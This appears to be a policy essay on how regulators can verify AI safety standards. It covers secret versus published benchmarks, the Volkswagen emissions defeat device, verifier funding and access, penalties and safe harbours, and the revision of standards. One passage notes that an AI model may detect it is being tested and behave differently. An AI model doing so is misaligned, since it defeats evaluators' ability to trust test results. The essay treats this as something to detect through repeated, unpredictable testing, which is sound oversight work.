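Test designers must decide how much of a test to publish, because developers can train on published questions, which inflates their models' scores. An executive at Scale AI, which builds tests with the US government, makes this argument in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale sells such tests, but coding scores fell once testers excluded memorised answers, which supports its argument. The US standards institute, NIST, also uses exclusive data in an evaluation programme it announced in July (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

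Another reason to keep cyber tests secret is that a realistic task may contain an unpatched flaw or a technique few attackers know. Semafor also says that early access gives the government a head start on attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

But secrecy keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in a test. AISI disclosed that a router error had given the models an easier start on its Zero Energy network, so readers could allow for it when interpreting the results. If a classified benchmark contained the same error, the NSA might designate a model wrongly, and the developer couldn't find out why. Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. If two companies' models were equally skilled and officials designated only one, the public would not know.

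A government can publish part of a standard and keep the rest secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the US has long published thresholds in its export rules, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The same division suits an uplift limit. A regulator can publish the description of the attacker, the kinds of task, the baseline tools, the number of attempts, the scoring method and X, while keeping secret the particular machines, flaws and answers in the next test.

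Publishing X lets developers aim for just below it, but those that succeed have still complied with the standard. If the test answers were also published, developers could pass without complying.

A second team can still replicate the results by repeating a sample of the secret tests. The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and work for the agencies concerned. The regulator could also release old tasks once software makers have fixed the flaws in them, so that anyone can check past decisions. De Mooy wants annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, none of which would help an attacker.

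### How Volkswagen defeated a test

Keeping test questions secret can prevent a developer from studying them, but it doesn't stop a product from behaving differently during a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

In the US emissions test, a car stood on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds and stops, and instruments measured the exhaust. The fixed schedule allowed fair comparisons between cars, but it also made a test easy to recognise. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation in September 2015, Volkswagen's software detected tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the running time and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

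In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University attached portable instruments to cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens that passed in the laboratory emitted far more than the limit on the road. Regulators refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and Volkswagen then admitted what it had done.

The evidence of the fraud came from measuring the same cars in normal use, though a secret driving schedule would have made the fraud harder. A dishonest AI developer could similarly apply stricter safeguards to accounts it knows belong to testers. As with coding tools, a verifier can catch this by repeating part of the test from ordinary accounts. If the safeguards block 95 of 100 attack requests from the official account but only 60 of 100 from ordinary accounts, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. For an open-weight model, the verifier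 can check that the file on the download page is identical to the one it tested. An AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, even if nobody at the company intended this.

A company that hosts an AI system can change its safeguards overnight after passing a test. Car crash tests, which US regulators run and publish according to the Associated Press, are less vulnerable to this kind of cheating because a manufacturer can't remotely change a car's steel frame. Verifiers of AI systems therefore need to repeat some tests after release, at times the developer can't predict.

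### Who pays the verifier, and what it can see

SB 813 lets a verifier accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, provided the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for passing, but the verifier still has a financial reason to avoid failing a customer it wants to keep. For example, a verifier that earns $5 million a year from testing one developer could lose that income if it gives a failing grade and the developer moves to a competitor the next year.

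A regulator can weaken this incentive by choosing the verifier and paying it from a fund to which all developers contribute. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal suggested government or pooled funding for the same reason, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This would reduce the competition that Hadfield and Clark value, because developers could no longer reward a verifier for being quick and cheap. The regulator could preserve some competition by giving more work to verifiers that do well on the cases with known answers.

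The Federation of American Scientists favours the federally funded centres partly because their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers' money. But they do rely on government money, which could compromise their independence if an agency wants a particular model for its own operations or wants to punish a company it dislikes.

Even an independent verifier may be unable to test whether a developer meets the standard if it sees only the public product. To test the uplift clause, it needs the model with and without safeguards, the developer's own test results, and records of attempts to get past the safeguards. To test a coding tool, it needs a random sample of real requests. The Associated Press reports that the largest AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. SB 813 gives verifiers no right of access. The draft Great American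 AI Act would require developers to provide unredacted materials, records and access to staff.

If the verifier holds a copy of an unprotected model, a thief could steal it from the verifier instead of the developer. The verifier could avoid storing a copy by testing on the developer's computers, but the developer could then watch the tests and learn the secret tasks. For the most dangerous models, the best place to test may be a government facility that neither controls.

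The verifier also needs permission to publish. Anthropic's proposal would bar evaluators from disclosing trade secrets or matters of national security but otherwise leave them mostly free to criticise. SB 813 lets a verifier redact parts of the annual report on its own methods if it explains the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. A regulator could apply the same rule to test results but forbid anyone to redact whether the system passed.

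### Penalties and safe harbours

Penalties have to be large enough to make hiding a failed test unprofitable. Suppose a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could earn an extra €300 million by releasing a model that exceeds the limit. The EU could fine it up to €600 million, or 3% of turnover. If the chance of detection were one in four, the expected fine would be at most €150 million, half the developer's gain. The regulator could raise the maximum fine or detect more violations. It could also order the developer to withdraw the model, which would end the profit.

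A US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would allow penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order to slow or shut down a system. The bill excludes incidents that happen during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. It came two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but its definitions would probably exclude that breach because, as Broadband Breakfast points out, it began in a test of an unreleased model.

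An honest failure should also lead to a restriction and a new test, while concealment or a rigged test should lead to a heavy fine. A developer that finds a new bypass, reports it and restricts its product has done what the regulator wants. If it were fined as much as a developer that hid a bypass, it would have less reason to look for one.

Developers often ask for a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that pass an approved test. The first version of SB 813 offered one. If a certified system injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. In the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

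The presumption would have given companies a reason to volunteer for testing, and the enacted law gives them no such reason. But a certificate can go out of date. Suppose a system passes in January, someone publishes a bypass in March, and attackers use it against a hospital in April. Whether the developer was careful enough in April depends on what it did about the bypass, and the January certificate is poor evidence of that. A narrower safe harbour would protect the developer from the regulator's penalties, but not from victims' lawsuits. It would apply if the attack used a bypass that nobody knew about when the system was tested and the developer responded promptly once it learned of it.

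Independent researchers need protection as well. The West Virginia team didn't need Volkswagen's permission to test a car on the road, but an AI company can close the account of anyone who tries to get past its safeguards. Its terms of use may also forbid the attempt. The law could protect researchers who attack only their own machines and report what they find privately before publishing it.

### Revising the standard

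The July version of SB 813 required a review of standards at least once a year. The enacted law requires its agency to review criteria "regularly". A fixed deadline is better, because everyone can see when the regulator misses it. Different parts of the standard also go out of date at different speeds.

| Part | Regular review | Reason for an early review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline tools and known bypasses | Every six months | A new free tool beats the listed ones, or someone publishes a bypass that works | Regulator |
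| Attack tasks and types of code flaw | Every year | Nearly everyone succeeds or fails at a task, or a real attack uses a method not on the list | Regulator |
| X, F and G | Every year | New evidence greatly changes the estimated number of attacks or the harm they cause | Regulator |
| Tolerable harm, B, and the threshold for a single disaster, H | Every three years | A disaster, or a change in what the public will accept | Legislature |

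Reports of real incidents could trigger many of these reviews, but existing reporting schemes may not collect the reports needed. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. An action counts only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). That definition would exclude an attack on a hospital that a criminal told a model to carry out, but an uplift standard needs reports of such attacks too.

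If the regulator revised the baseline every six months, the list could change partway through a trial as long as RAND's, which took several months, and the developer would have to start again. The standard should therefore let a developer finish, within a time limit, under the list in force when the trial began. The verifier can use cheaper automated runs to check whether any newer tool or bypass would probably change the result.

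Models already on sale need one rule for changes that make the test easier to pass and another for changes that make it harder. A better free tool usually reduces a system's measured uplift, so the regulator can apply the new baseline at once, subject to the cumulative cap. A new attack task or bypass can make a previously passing system fail, so its developer should have time to retest it, unless the regulator has enough evidence to use its emergency power. The EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. Two years may be reasonable for a change in paperwork, but it is far too long for a bypass that attackers are already using.

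A developer that met the standard at release shouldn't pay a fine for failing a later version, but it should have to restrict a hosted system that no longer passes. It can't restrict copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. It can stop distributing the model, and the regulator can warn defenders and add the model to the baseline tools.

Coding tools leave something else behind. If the regulator adds a new type of flaw to the list, the provider can update its tool within days, but the shop owner's login page still contains the code that the old version wrote. A provider that keeps records of its output can search them for the new flaw and notify the customers affected. This would be cheap compared with the harm it could prevent, so the updating rule should require it:

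> The regulator must review the baseline tools and known bypasses every six months, and the tasks, types of flaw and limits every year. It must start an early review within 30 days of evidence that a free tool, a bypass or a real attack has made any of them out of date. It must publish each change and its reasons, but may withhold test items still in use. A trial that began before a change counts if it ends within six months. The developer of a released system must retest it within three months of a change that could make it fail. If the system fails, the developer must restrict or withdraw it, or stop distributing it if users can download it. The developer owes no penalty if the system met the standard in force at its release. When the regulator adds a type of flaw, the provider of a coding tool must search the code it has lawfully kept and tell affected customers what it finds.
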